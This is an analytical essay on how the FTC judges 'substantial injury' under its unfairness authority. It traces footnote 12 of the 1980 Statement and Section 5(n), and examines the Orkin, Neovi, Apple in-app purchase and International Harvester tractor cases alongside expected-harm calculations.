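# Probability and magnitude of harm in the FTC's substantial-injury test

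## The unfairness test and the footnote on substantial injury

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency with general responsibility for protecting consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1994, the FTC has been able to ban a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury must also meet two other conditions, but the first question is whether it is substantial. That is hard to judge when the harm to each person is small or has not happened yet.

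In a footnote to a policy letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) wrote that "a small harm to a large number of people" may be a substantial injury, and that so may "a significant risk of concrete harm". The second phrase matters most for products that will probably hurt nobody but could hurt a few people very badly. The Commission has applied this kind of reasoning to tractors and data security. Whether it could also apply to an AI system with a small chance of causing a catastrophe depends largely on how one reads that phrase and the statute that came after it.

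### What Section 5 forbids

Congress passed the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) to protect competition. Section 5 at first banned only "unfair methods of competition", and in 1931 the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Raladam* that the Commission could not use this ban against conduct that harmed consumers unless it also showed harm to a competitor. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in 1938 to override that decision. Senator Burton Wheeler wanted the law to treat injury to consumers as seriously as injury to merchants. *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), by the law professor Luke Herrine, explains that the 1938 ban now covers nearly every business that deals with consumers.

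The Commission can enforce the ban case by case or by writing a rule for a whole industry. In a typical case its lawyers bring a complaint before an administrative law judge inside the agency. The commissioners can then review the judge's decision afresh, and a company that loses before them can go to a federal court of appeals. If the Commission wins, the company must stop the practice.

Deception is the simpler of the two charges. The Commission has to show a misleading claim of a kind that matters to consumers. It need not weigh the claim's benefits, because the law presumes that falsehoods have none worth protecting. An unfairness charge does require the Commission to weigh benefits, but it covers conduct in which nobody told the victim anything false. J. Howard Beales, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave an example in *The Federal Trade Commission's Use of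 Unfairness Authority* (2003). The Commission sued a sender of bulk email, Brian Westby, alleging that he put other people's addresses in the "from" line. Thousands of undeliverable messages then bounced back to those people, along with angry replies. They had not relied on any claim of Westby's, so the Commission could address their injury through an unfairness charge but not a deception charge.

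The difference between deception and unfairness matters in practice when a risk is remote. A seller who doesn't disclose a very rare hazard may not have deceived anyone in the legal sense. In the tractor case *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission rejected the deception charge but found the company's silence unfair.

### Why the Commission wrote the 1980 Statement

For a quarter of a century after 1938 the Commission did little with the word "unfair". It tended to call bad conduct "unfair and deceptive", Beales notes, without trying to separate the two. That changed in 1964, when it issued a rule on cigarette labels and advertising and listed the factors it would look at in deciding whether a practice was unfair:

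- whether the practice offends public policy, as statutes, the common law or other sources have established it;
- whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous;
- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesspeople.

The last factor doesn't include the word "likely" or mention risk. Yet the rule was about the health hazards of smoking, and most of that harm lay in the future and would affect only some smokers. So the Commission was treating a probabilistic harm as an injury from the start, without saying how probable it had to be.

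The Supreme Court took up the factors eight years later in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). The Commission had ordered a trading-stamp company to drop certain policies because they restrained competition, but an appeals court had found that they did not. Before the Supreme Court, the Commission argued instead that it could forbid practices that hurt consumers whether or not they hurt competition. The justices agreed in principle, compared the Commission to "a court of equity", and quoted the 1964 factors with apparent approval in a footnote. They still ruled against the Commission because its order rested on competition alone, so the broad language was not needed to decide the case. The Court gave no guidance on how to weigh the factors, although, as Beales points out, it suggested that any one of them might be enough by itself.

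Accounts of what followed differ. According to Beales, the Commission took the Court's remarks as permission to base rules on public policy or its own moral judgment, and it proposed a series of them. One would have required advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to use only the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. Beales complains that nobody, anywhere in the record of that proceeding, considered how likely or how large the injury to consumers might be. The most notorious proposal would have banned advertising directed at children. The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny". Congress at one point withheld funding and shut the FTC for several days, and it barred new rules that used unfairness to restrict advertising.

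Herrine (2021), by contrast, set out in *The Folklore of Unfairness* to challenge the standard story of a self-righteous agency that overreached and failed. In the later article, Herrine attributes much of that story to the Reagan-era officials who took over the Commission after 1980, some of whom had helped drive the backlash. Beales is not neutral either, since he wrote an earlier history of unfairness with Timothy Muris, a leading figure on that side. But both accounts agree that by 1980 powerful members of Congress were ready to strip the Commission of its unfairness authority, and that the Commission had to show that this authority had limits.

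The 1980 Statement was the Commission's reply to a letter of 13 June 1980 from Senators Wendell Ford and John Danforth, the chairman and ranking minority member of the Senate's consumer subcommittee. The senators were planning oversight hearings on unfairness, and they asked whether Congress should confine the Commission to false or deceptive advertising. The Commission replied on 17 December, in the last weeks of the Carter administration, and all five commissioners signed. They presented the Statement as a synthesis of decided cases and existing rules, but in practice it narrowed the 1964 list considerably. The commissioners dropped the "immoral or unscrupulous" factor, saying they had never relied on it alone. They also gave public policy a mostly supporting role and made consumer injury the centre of the inquiry.

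### The three-part test and footnote 12

Under the 1980 Statement, an injury makes a practice unfair if the injury is substantial, the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

Under the second test, the commissioners promised to count both the benefits of the practice and the costs of the remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate and invest. The third test reflects an expectation that consumers will normally protect themselves by shopping around. It is meant for cases where a seller interferes with that, for instance by withholding critical information about a product, or by taking a home furnace apart for inspection and refusing to put it back together until the owner agrees to buy something. The commissioners conceded that consumers could in theory avoid nearly any injury by hiring experts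 to test every product, but said this may be too expensive to be practical.

Beales ties the first two tests more closely together than the Statement does. On Beales's reading, an injury is substantial if it is real and large compared with any offsetting benefits, so a fairly modest injury is enough where the practice has no benefits, as with Westby's forged addresses. Under the Statement, the Commission first decides whether the injury is substantial, then whether anything outweighs it. This order matters for remote risks because, if substantiality is a separate test, a harm that is too unlikely fails it and the Commission never compares that harm with the cost of preventing it.

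In a few sentences on substantial injury, the Commission says it "is not concerned with trivial or merely speculative harms." It adds that most cases involve money, but that "[u]nwarranted health and safety risks may also support a finding of unfairness." Emotional distress and offended taste ordinarily do not count.

In the sentence on health and safety, the commissioners wrote "risks" rather than "injuries". Their example was a 1973 case against Philip Morris, which had handed out free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The Commission's summary mentions no child who was cut, so the danger alone seems to have been enough. The case is a weak precedent, though, because the company settled by consent and no court tested the theory. The word "unwarranted" is also a limit, since some risks are worth taking.

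Footnote 12 is attached to the sentence excluding trivial and speculative harms. The commissioners used the word "however" to narrow that exclusion, and each half of the note seems to correspond to one of the two adjectives. A loss of a few dollars is trivial to the person who bears it, but may be substantial if enough people bear it. A harm that has not happened may look speculative, but may be substantial if the risk is significant and the harm is concrete.

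The commissioners gave no figure in the footnote for a "large number" or a "significant" risk. They also cited no case as an example, although they cited one in the next footnote. They wrote that an injury fitting one of the descriptions "may" be substantial, so such an injury does not automatically qualify.

Two other passages in the Statement show some reluctance to take on large technical hazards. If another agency has primary jurisdiction over a health or safety matter, the commissioners wrote, action by the FTC "might not be appropriate". They also recalled turning down a petition for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of aerosol propellants, because the Commission thought the other scientific and legislative bodies already studying fluorocarbon safety were better placed to deal with it. Both passages concern which institution should act and don't change the meaning of substantial injury,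 but anyone who wants the FTC to take on such a hazard will face this objection.

### What Congress enacted in 1994

The 1980 Statement was a weakly binding policy letter that a later Commission could have replaced. Congress removed that possibility with the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*, which added Section 5(n) to the FTC Act. Under this provision, the Commission has "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" and meets conditions about avoidability and countervailing benefits, which are worded nearly as they were in the 1980 Statement. The Commission may consider established public policies as evidence but may not make them the primary basis of a decision. These limits apply to both individual cases and industry-wide rules.

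The injury clause barely changed in Congress. Senators Bryan, Gorton and Danforth (Danforth had received the Commission's letter in 1980) introduced the Senate bill, the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1993*, in June 1993. The Senate commerce committee sent it to the floor in August with a report, S. Rep. 103-130. The clause already contained the phrase "causes or is likely to cause", and it was unchanged when the Senate passed its version on 22 September. The Senate and House bargained over other provisions. The final Act, which President Clinton signed on 26 August 1994, added the sentences on public policy and dropped the Senate's permanent ban on new advertising rules based on unfairness. A trade publication, The Tan Sheet, in *FTC reauthorization*, described the result as a compromise that let the Commission regulate unfairness in advertising for the first time since 1980,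 subject to the new definition.

Neither half of footnote 12 is in the statute. Section 5(n) does not refer to small harms to many people, significant risk or speculative harm, and the Act does not define "substantial" or "likely".

It is unclear how much to read into that omission. Beales describes the 1994 law as codifying the three-part test, and if Congress was adopting the Commission's test, it plausibly also adopted the Commission's understanding of "substantial injury", including the footnote. Congress's silence alone is weak evidence of a repeal. Congress also left out the first half of the footnote, yet Beales, who did not favor a loose unfairness standard, still assumed nine years later that a small harm to a large number of consumers could be substantial.

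The better argument that Congress changed the test rests on its addition of the word "likely". In the 1980 Statement, probability is part of what makes an injury substantial, so a significant risk of harm may be enough. Section 5(n) treats probability separately, placing "likely" outside the phrase "substantial injury". In ordinary speech, a significant risk need not be a likely one. A one-in-fifty chance of dying in surgery is a significant risk, but few patients would say they were likely to die. Officials at the FTC later disagreed over this distinction in the case of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory. An administrative law judge at the agency dismissed the charges in 2015 for lack of proof that harm was probable. The commissioners reversed that decision the next year, holding that harm need not be probable, as the law firm Willkie reported in *FTC Finds Harm in LabMD Data Security Practices*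 (2016).

### Expected harm

The usual way to put likelihood and size on one scale is to multiply them. The expected harm of a practice is the probability of each possible outcome times the harm in that outcome, added up over all the outcomes:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Here each p is a probability and each h is the size of the harm that goes with it.

Suppose a company sells a heater to 100,000 households, and each heater has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that does $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 per household (0.0001 × $200,000), or $2 million in total, from an average of ten fires. Now suppose another company adds an unauthorised $20 charge to the bills of 100,000 customers, who are certain to lose $2 million in total. The two practices cause the same expected harm, although almost every heater buyer will lose nothing and every customer of the second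 company will lose $20.

These two companies correspond roughly to the two halves of footnote 12, which concern different factors in total expected harm. In simple cases like these, that total is the number of people exposed, times the chance that each suffers the harm, times the size of the harm. In the first half of the note, the harm to each person is small and more or less certain, and the number of people makes it substantial. In the second half, the harm may never happen, and the question is how far its probability can fall before the risk stops being significant. The second half sets no minimum number of people, so a significant risk to a few might be enough.

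The third quantity, the size of the harm to each person, hardly figures in the note. In the first half, it is small by definition. The second half requires "concrete" harm, which need not be severe, since a broken wrist is as concrete as a death. Neither the commissioners in 1980 nor Congress in 1994 wrote that size must count, but someone who accepts the multiplication can reasonably infer it. If a heater starts fires a hundred times less often but each fire does a hundred times the damage, the expected harm is unchanged.

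## Small harm to a large number of people

If a company takes $10 from each of a million customers, it has taken $10 million, but no customer has much reason to sue because the filing fee alone could exceed the loss. Aggregation lets the Commission add up these small losses and treat them as one substantial injury. In *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Clark (1988) traced the idea to the early years of the FTC Act. Justice Louis Brandeis had written in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) that the Commission may have reason to act when losses are serious in total but too small individually to justify private suits.

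The FTC similarly noted in 1980 that a lawsuit for damages may cost an individual consumer too much to be practical. Many victims also never notice the loss. Beales describes cramming, a 1990s scheme in which companies added small charges to telephone bills for services nobody had ordered. Some customers paid without noticing, while others gave up after finding the charge hard to reverse.

The Commission doesn't need a client with a large claim, and one order can cover every customer. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, can also address small harms to many people, but only if a lawyer expects a fee that makes the case worth bringing.

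### Orkin's termite contracts

Between 1966 and early 1975 Orkin, a pest control company, sold termite treatment with a "lifetime" guarantee. Customers kept the guarantee in force by paying an annual renewal fee stated in the contract. In August 1980 the company began notifying about 207,000 of these customers that their fees would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. A customer with an $18 fee would pay about $7 more each year, and one with a $37 fee about $15 more.

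By August 1984 Orkin had raised the fees of 142,902 customers. It estimated that the increases brought in $7,515,674 through 1984, which is about $53 per customer, or $12 a year. Beales puts the annual figure lower, at roughly $7, and few people would hire a lawyer over either amount.

In early 1980, before Orkin raised its fees, its president wrote a memo on the "pros and cons" of an increase. The only item under "pros" was about $2.3 million in extra income, or roughly $10 per account. The "cons" included lawsuits and complaints. Orkin later cancelled the increase for about 21,500 customers who complained, but did not tell the others that complaining might work. Most of those 21,500 had signed up in 1968, when a company pamphlet promised that the fee "never increases".

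The Commission found the increases unfair, and in 1988 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld its order. Clark wrote for the court that the undisputed $7 million supported a finding of substantial injury, even if each customer lost little in a year. Customers got no better service for the higher fee, so no benefit offset their losses. Clark called the level of injury "extraordinary", which suggests a smaller total would also have been enough, but the court did not have to decide how much smaller.

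The ruling did not return the money. The Justice Department's *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a December 1988 brief urging the Supreme Court not to hear the case, pointed out that the order only required Orkin to reverse the increases and stop overcharging. To recover the $7 million, the Commission would have to bring a separate court action and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

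### Qchex's unverified checks

Orkin's own records gave the Commission a total, but it had no exact count in its case against Neovi. From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could enter bank account details and have a check drawn on that account and sent to someone. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (2010), Judge McKeown explained that the site did little to confirm that the account belonged to the user, and that thieves took advantage. Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks with a face value of over $402 million, more than half the value of all the checks drawn through the site.

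The defendants argued that the finding of substantial injury was speculative. The trial judge had conceded that the exact number of fraudulent checks could not be determined. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the share of the money coming from frozen accounts was sufficient proof. So the Commission needs solid evidence of the scale of a harm, but not a list of victims. The court also rejected the argument that victims would have had to protect their accounts anyway because the thieves already had their bank details. A company that helps cause an injury cannot excuse itself by saying that someone else would have caused it.

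*Neovi* is an awkward example of small harm, because the average check from the frozen accounts was for about $2,600. One woman received a $4,000 Qchex check from a con man and wired $3,000 of it to Nigeria at his suggestion before learning that the check was worthless. The harm was small mainly for people whose banks refunded them. They still spent time and money getting the refund and could not use the money while they waited. The trial judge counted this as injury. McKeown quoted both halves of footnote 12 and did not say which one applied.

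### Apple's fifteen-minute window

Consumers gained nothing from Orkin's fee increases and little, if anything, from unverified checks. Apple's practice was convenient for most people it affected, and the commissioners disagreed about whether it was unfair.

The case concerned games that children played on iPhones and iPads. Inside a game, a child could buy virtual items for between 99 cents and $99.99, and Apple charged the parent's account. Apple asked for the parent's password. Entering it approved the purchase and also let the child keep buying for fifteen minutes without the password, but Apple didn't disclose this in the prompt. Tens of thousands of people complained about unauthorised charges totalling millions of dollars. Many of the charges were small, but some parents reported losing hundreds or thousands of dollars.

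In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get informed consent before charging. Apple could keep the fifteen-minute window if it told account holders about it. The FTC accepted the settlement by three votes to one and made it final after a public comment period.

Commissioner Joshua Wright's dissent is published in the FTC's *Apple Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2014). Wright accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but argued that the Commission must judge its size against any offsetting benefits. He considered the "tens of thousands" of complaints few relative to the 50 billion app downloads Apple had recently announced. He also compared a hypothetical $325 million in unauthorised purchases, ten times the minimum refund, with Apple's sales over about five years.

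| Assumed harm | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 complaints | 50 billion app downloads | 0.0004% |
| $325 million in purchases | Apple's total sales | about 0.06% |
| $325 million in purchases | Sales of Apple's mobile devices | about 0.08% |
| $325 million in purchases | App Store sales | about 4.6% |

Wright thought device sales were relevant because people buy an iPhone partly for its apps, so an annoying app store makes the phone worth less. A designer has to choose one level of guidance for customers with different needs. Wright wrote that if a drug overdose could be very harmful, both the maker and the customers want prominent warnings and perhaps a childproof cap. If the possible harm is small, the same precautions may burden people more than they benefit them. Wright accepted that a very severe harm to a few people can be substantial, so his argument from percentages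 was mainly about modest losses.

Two of the three commissioners in the majority, Ramirez and Brill (2014), replied in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* that total downloads and total sales had no bearing on the extent of the harm, because the case was about parents whose children played certain games. They also thought the complaints understated the harm, because Apple's stated policy that all sales were final would have deterred some parents from complaining, and others would not have bothered over a small charge. In their view, a company with "a vast user base" is not entitled to injure large numbers of people just because they are a small percentage of its customers. They added that Wright had confused two parts of the test, since the Commission weighs benefits only after it has found a substantial injury.

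The third, Maureen Ohlhausen, later set out the argument at greater length in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* (2016), which treats substantial injury as a threshold that a harm either reaches or doesn't. She notes that when the Commission found the injury substantial in the tractor case, it looked at how many people had been hurt and did not divide by the number of tractors. She also objects that Wright counted the wrong benefits. Apple's failure to mention the window did not produce all the benefits of the iPhone, she argues, so the Commission should weigh only what customers and Apple gained from the missing notice. Otherwise, a large company with popular products could get away with harm that would get a small company into trouble.

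### Whether the denominator matters

The majority had the better argument on substantial injury. A product's benefits, like its harms, usually grow with its number of users. Suppose the average user of an app loses 10 cents to unwanted charges and gains $5 in convenience. The harm is 2% of the benefit whether the app has a thousand users or a billion. If substantiality depended on that ratio, the number of people would cancel out, and the Commission would have had no reason to write in 1980 that a small harm to a *large number* of people may be substantial. The wording of Section 5(n) also supports the majority, because Congress made countervailing benefits a separate condition.

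Wright relied mainly on Beales's statement that a substantial injury must be "large compared to any offsetting benefits". Read alone, that sentence supports Wright, but the sentences just before it describe cases where the total injury is small yet still substantial because the practice has little or no benefit. Ohlhausen therefore reads Beales as widening the category of substantial injury, not narrowing it. Her reading seems more natural in context, though Beales was giving a personal view and not the Commission's.

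Still, Wright noticed a real problem. If only the total injury counts, almost any flaw in a product with a billion users will cause substantial injury, and this part of the test will screen out very few cases against large companies. Beales gives the example of the telephone network, which handles hundreds of millions of transactions a day and automatically bills each one to the line that made the call. Some errors and fraud are inevitable, but Beales would not call the billing system unfair, because customers benefit greatly from not having to enter a PIN for every call. This reasoning relies on the system's benefits, so one can accept it without calling the total injury trivial.

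When the Commission does weigh benefits, it needs a denominator, because every user bears the cost of a remedy and only some users gain from it. Ohlhausen reworks a calculation of Wright's that shows how much depends on the choice. Let *s* be the share of customers whom a notice would save from an unwanted charge, and suppose that each would otherwise spend $11.95 worth of time getting a refund. The notice is worth having if its cost to each of the other customers, per transaction, is less than

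*s* × $11.95 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Wright set *s* at 0.08%, the figure for device sales, and got a limit of about one cent, or 1.5 seconds of a customer's time. Ohlhausen objected that this compares the price of items in a game with the price of a phone. She used the 4.6% figure for App Store sales and got 58 cents, or about a minute and a half. The right value of *s* would be the share of all users who were harmed, but Ohlhausen acknowledged that this number was not available.

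The notice probably passes on either figure. Apple had to show it only once per device, so a customer who spent 30 seconds on it and then made 20 transactions would lose an average of 1.5 seconds per transaction. The average American was downloading almost nine apps a month. No court reviewed this reasoning, because Apple settled.

### Where a harm stops being trivial

Neither the Commission nor Congress has set a minimum dollar amount for each person's loss or for the total, and the loss need not be financial. Beales describes the Commission's case against Zuccarini, who registered some 6,000 misspelled web addresses and trapped visitors in a series of advertising windows that could take twenty minutes to close. Beales considers this injury especially substantial when multiplied by the many thousands of people affected.

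Some harms are trivial even when added up across many people. The Commission brought a case against Philips over rebate checks, some of which customers received months late. Beales suggests that if a company sends rebates only a few days late, even the total loss may be negligible. At 5% interest, a five-day delay on a $50 rebate costs a customer about 3 cents, or about $34,000 across a million customers. A six-month delay costs each customer $1.25, or $1.25 million in total. The harm grows steadily with the delay, so one cannot tell from the arithmetic alone when it becomes substantial.

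Beales is willing to accept a small total harm when a practice has no benefits. That is sensible enforcement policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold that ignores benefits. If the Commission treats $50,000 as substantial in a case of pure fraud and as trivial in a case about late rebates, it is already considering the practice's benefits. In that limited sense, Wright was describing something the Commission probably does.

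The opposite extreme is a loss too small for any one person to notice. One cent taken from each of a billion people comes to $10 million, more than Orkin collected. The wording of footnote 12 seems to cover such a loss. These cases leave open whether a court would agree, because Orkin's and Apple's customers lost enough that many of them complained.

### From small harms to small risks

Adding up harms works well in these cases because the harms had already happened and the Commission could count them, at least roughly. Only the loss to each person was small, and in *Neovi* even that was often large. By contrast, when many people face a small *risk*, most of them will lose nothing, but a few may lose a great deal.

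Yet if the risk falls on each person independently, the total can be fairly predictable even when no one can tell who will be harmed. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that at least one of them will be is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For the 100,000 heaters in the earlier example, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire, the chance of no fires is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of between five and fifteen fires is about 92%.

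The likelihood that anyone will be harmed depends on the expected number of victims, which is the number of people exposed (*N*) multiplied by each person's probability of harm (*p*). Exposing a large number of people therefore does not guarantee that someone will be harmed. If a company sells 1,000 households a heater with a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning the house, the expected number of burned houses is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that no house will burn.

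One can describe the Apple case in the same way. Wright's figure of four complaints per million downloads is also the chance, beforehand, that any one download will lead to a complaint. By refusing to treat that tiny fraction as a reason to dismiss the harm, Ramirez and Brill in effect allowed many small chances to add up. The same is true of *Neovi*, since a thief was very unlikely to draw on any one bank customer's account through Qchex. These cases give fairly good support for extending the reasoning from small harms to small risks, at least when the risks are independent.

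Small harm to a large number of people is weaker support for acting before anyone has been hurt. The Commission had Orkin's revenue figures, Qchex's frozen accounts and complaints about Apple. For a new product with no record, it would have to estimate the probability of harm, *p*, and if that estimate is ten times too high, the expected total harm is too.

It is also unclear which half of footnote 12 applies. Ten families who each lose $200,000 in a fire have not suffered a small harm. To fit the heaters under "small harm to a large number", the Commission would have to say that each of the 100,000 households suffers a $20 harm just by owning one, although about 99,990 of them never have a fire. An economist might accept this, since a household might well pay $20 to insure against the risk. A court would probably find it more natural to ask whether the heater created a significant risk of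 concrete harm to the families who could lose their homes.

The comparison depends on each person's risk being independent. If a risk is shared, so that it harms either everyone exposed or no one, adding people increases the possible damage but not the probability that any occurs.

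## Rare but severe harm: the International Harvester tractors

Fuel fires on International Harvester tractors injured farmers in separate accidents, so the risk was independent from one tractor to the next. Any one tractor had about a 9 in a million chance of seriously injuring someone over more than 40 years, but with more than a million tractors, some injuries were almost certain. *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) required the FTC to decide whether a company's failure to warn of such a rare but severe harm could be unlawful. The FTC appended the 1980 Statement to the decision and relied on the case three decades later in *LabMD*.

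### How the tractors sprayed fuel

The fuel tank on these tractors sat between the engine and the driver. The engine and the hot air from the radiator fan could heat the fuel to as much as 65°F above the surrounding air, and gasoline begins to vaporise at about 95°F. If vapour formed faster than it could escape through the vent in the fuel cap, pressure built up and kept the hot liquid from boiling. When the driver took off the cap, the pressure dropped, some of the fuel boiled at once, and liquid and vapour shot out of the tank, an event known as fuel geysering.

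In one of Harvester's tests, the fuel rose 20 feet and the tank lost seven gallons. The exhaust manifold could reach 1,200°F, far above the temperature at which gasoline ignites without a spark. One farmer, Wayne Shawback, testified that the fuel caught fire before he could switch off the motor and that he "was one ball of fire."

A driver who kept the cap tightly closed until the engine cooled was safe. But a tractor with too much pressure in its tank sputtered, surged or stalled, much like one running out of fuel. Some older models had no fuel gauge, so the natural response was to open the tank and look, which was dangerous while the engine was hot.

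Harvester built 1,363,063 of these tractors between 1939 and 1978. Administrative law judge John Mathias heard testimony about twelve accidents with serious injuries. Charles Kraus died in one of them in 1978, and eleven other people suffered burns, many of them disfiguring. The company acknowledged one or two more deaths that might have involved geysering. There was evidence of more than 90 geysering incidents in all, but Harvester had lost or discarded some of its early files, and people had not reported every accident to the company.

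Harvester received its first complaints in 1955 and its first report of an injury in 1957. In 1958 it sent a warning to its dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on to customers. By 1963 injured people were suing. That year, in the manuals for new tractors, the company began warning against removing the fuel cap from a hot or running machine, but did not explain what might happen. It put a similar warning on a fuel tank decal in 1976, by which time it had almost stopped making gasoline tractors. In August 1980 Harvester finally wrote to about 630,000 customers to describe the danger and offer a free cap that would prevent it. The programme cost about $2.8 million.

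Harvester had started planning the programme in 1979, before the FTC began investigating. The Commission still issued a complaint in October 1980. Commissioner Paul Rand Dixon dissented because he saw little point in litigating over a remedy the company had nearly completed.

### Why the low rate defeated the deception charge

Mathias found in 1982 that Harvester's silence was both deceptive and unfair. The FTC upheld only the unfairness finding, in an opinion by Commissioner Douglas.

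A seller can deceive people by staying silent if the circumstances imply something false. Offering a tractor for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for farm work. The majority held that Harvester's tractors met this standard because the danger was so small. Over more than 40 years, there were twelve injury accidents among about 1.3 million tractors, a rate below .001 percent. A government study of tractor accidents had not listed geysering separately, and Harvester's own engineers commonly removed the fuel caps during tests. The majority reasoned that a seller implies only that a product is reasonably safe, since no product is free of all hazards.

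The company had wanted to measure the risk per hour of operation, which made it look smaller still. It calculated one geysering incident per 500 million hours, based on a count of between 30 and 60 incidents. A rate per tractor is more useful, because a farmer deciding whether to open the cap every day for years would want to know the risk over those years.

The majority found no false implication, which left only a "pure omission", meaning a subject on which the seller has said nothing and implied nothing. It refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive. Buyers may have mistaken beliefs about almost anything, from the sodium in canned beans to the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and people can get hurt on a tractor in dozens of ways. If every such omission were deceptive, sellers would have to disclose so much that a television advertisement would have no room for anything else.

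Because accidents were rare, the majority judged the hazard under the unfairness test, which requires the Commission to weigh costs against benefits, rather than the deception test, which does not. They specifically denied that the accident rate was "inconsequential" or that people injured in rare mishaps deserve no legal protection.

### Why the silence was still unfair

The majority dealt with substantial injury in a few sentences. At least one person had died and eleven others had suffered burns, many of them severe. The commissioners upheld the unfairness charge based on the number of victims, although in the same opinion they used the accident rate to reject the deception charge.

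The majority cited footnote 12 in support, but their paraphrase changed its meaning. They wrote that the 1980 Statement covers "conduct causing a very severe harm to a small number" of people. Neither half of the footnote mentions severity, but the majority apparently took "a significant risk of concrete harm" to include it. This is some of the best early evidence that the Commission thought severity could make up for a small number of victims.

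However, the paraphrase also replaced "risk" with "harm". A very severe harm to a small number of people sounds like something that has already happened. Elsewhere in the opinion, the majority wrote that unfairness cases "usually involve actual and completed harms". They added in a note that the Commission may also act on likely injury, citing the 1980 Statement's reference to health and safety "risks", but said this was not the usual practice.

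The majority then asked whether any benefit outweighed the injuries. Farmers' only benefit from Harvester's silence was any savings passed on to them because the company did not pay for warnings. The commissioners compared the $2.8 million with the deaths and burns a warning could have prevented, and said they had "no doubt" that the comparison favoured disclosure. They also thought a clear warning in the manual might have been enough, at a lower cost.

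Harvester's strongest defence was that farmers could have avoided all of these accidents by leaving the cap alone. Most people know it is unwise to open a gasoline tank above a hot engine, and some manuals warned against it. The majority replied that people also need to understand why a precaution is necessary. One victim had taken off fuel caps "many, many" times without trouble. Another, Clowes, loosened the cap two to four times a day to stop it hissing, and was later involved in a geysering accident.

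The rarity of the hazard helped the Commission show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Someone who has done something safely a thousand times will reasonably conclude that it is safe, while the manufacturer receives reports from all over the country and can see a pattern that no single customer could. A low probability can therefore make it easier to show that an injury was not reasonably avoidable, even though it makes it harder to show that the injury is substantial.

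### What the warning cost per injury

Dividing the $2.8 million by the twelve known injury accidents gives a cost of about $233,000 per accident. The majority did not do this calculation, but it roughly illustrates the comparison they were making. A programme that prevented twelve such accidents would be worth its cost if preventing each death or severe burn was worth more than that amount. The cost was about $2 for each tractor Harvester had built, to remove a risk of about 9 in a million.

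This is only a rough guide, because a warning sent in 1980 could not prevent earlier accidents. Twelve accidents in 40 years is 0.3 a year. At that rate, a perfectly effective warning would have prevented three accidents over the next ten years.

| Injury accidents prevented | Assumption | Cost per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The known pace continues for ten years | about $933,000 |
| 12 | As many future accidents as known past ones | about $233,000 |
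| 24 | As above, with one unreported accident for each known one | about $117,000 |

It is unclear which of these rows is closest to the truth. The number of accidents might have fallen as farmers scrapped old tractors, or risen because refiners had been making gasoline more volatile. Not everyone who received the letter would have read it or fitted the new cap. The table also leaves out the property destroyed in the accidents.

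A better comparison for judging Harvester's conduct would start in 1963, the year from which Mathias found that the company had a duty to warn its customers. It would require knowing how many of the injuries came after that date and what an adequate warning would have cost at the time. Kraus died fifteen years after the duty began. A paragraph in the manual would have cost very little, but it would not have reached many owners of older tractors.

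The FTC majority avoided this kind of precision. They said in a note that they would not put an exact dollar value on a life or an injury, and that they would give consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases involving physical safety. But they wanted to keep an overall sense of how costs compared with benefits, and would not impose "compliance costs of millions of dollars in order to prevent a bruised elbow."

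Severity clearly matters in that remark. If the twelve victims had suffered only bruises, the accident rate and the cost of the warning would have been the same, but the Commission would presumably have dismissed the case. But the remark comes from the majority's discussion of costs and benefits, so it doesn't establish that severity can make an improbable injury *substantial*.

The refusal to name a figure made little difference to Harvester, because few people would value preventing a death or a disfiguring burn at less than $233,000. It would matter more to a company whose warning cost $10 million per injury prevented, because that company could not tell from the opinion whether it had to issue the warning.

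### Bailey's objection to counting injuries

Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that Harvester's silence was unfair and, with some hesitation, that no order was needed. She dissented because she thought the silence was also deceptive. She disagreed with the majority largely about how to measure risk, so her dissent is also relevant to the unfairness test.

Bailey found no basis in the Commission's earlier decisions for requiring a minimum rate of injury before a seller's silence could be misleading. She argued that when a company implies its product is safe, the meaning of that message is fixed at the time of sale and doesn't change because few people later die. She would have asked whether the conditions that lead to an accident can reasonably be expected to occur and put substantial numbers of people at risk, rather than looking at the accident rate.

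Pressure could build up in any of these Harvester tractors during ordinary work, and it was reasonably likely that drivers would open the cap or fail to secure it. Bailey concluded that the danger was present every time a farmer used the tractor, and that the accidents only helped to confirm it. Harvester also knew about the danger, because in 1964 its own engineers had described the build-up of vapour and pressure as "a definite safety hazard".

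Bailey then imagined that Harvester had stayed silent until 130 farmers, about ten times the actual number, had been killed or severely disfigured. The rate would still have been only about .01 percent, so under the majority's reasoning the company's silence might still not have been deceptive. She thought any test with this result must be wrong.

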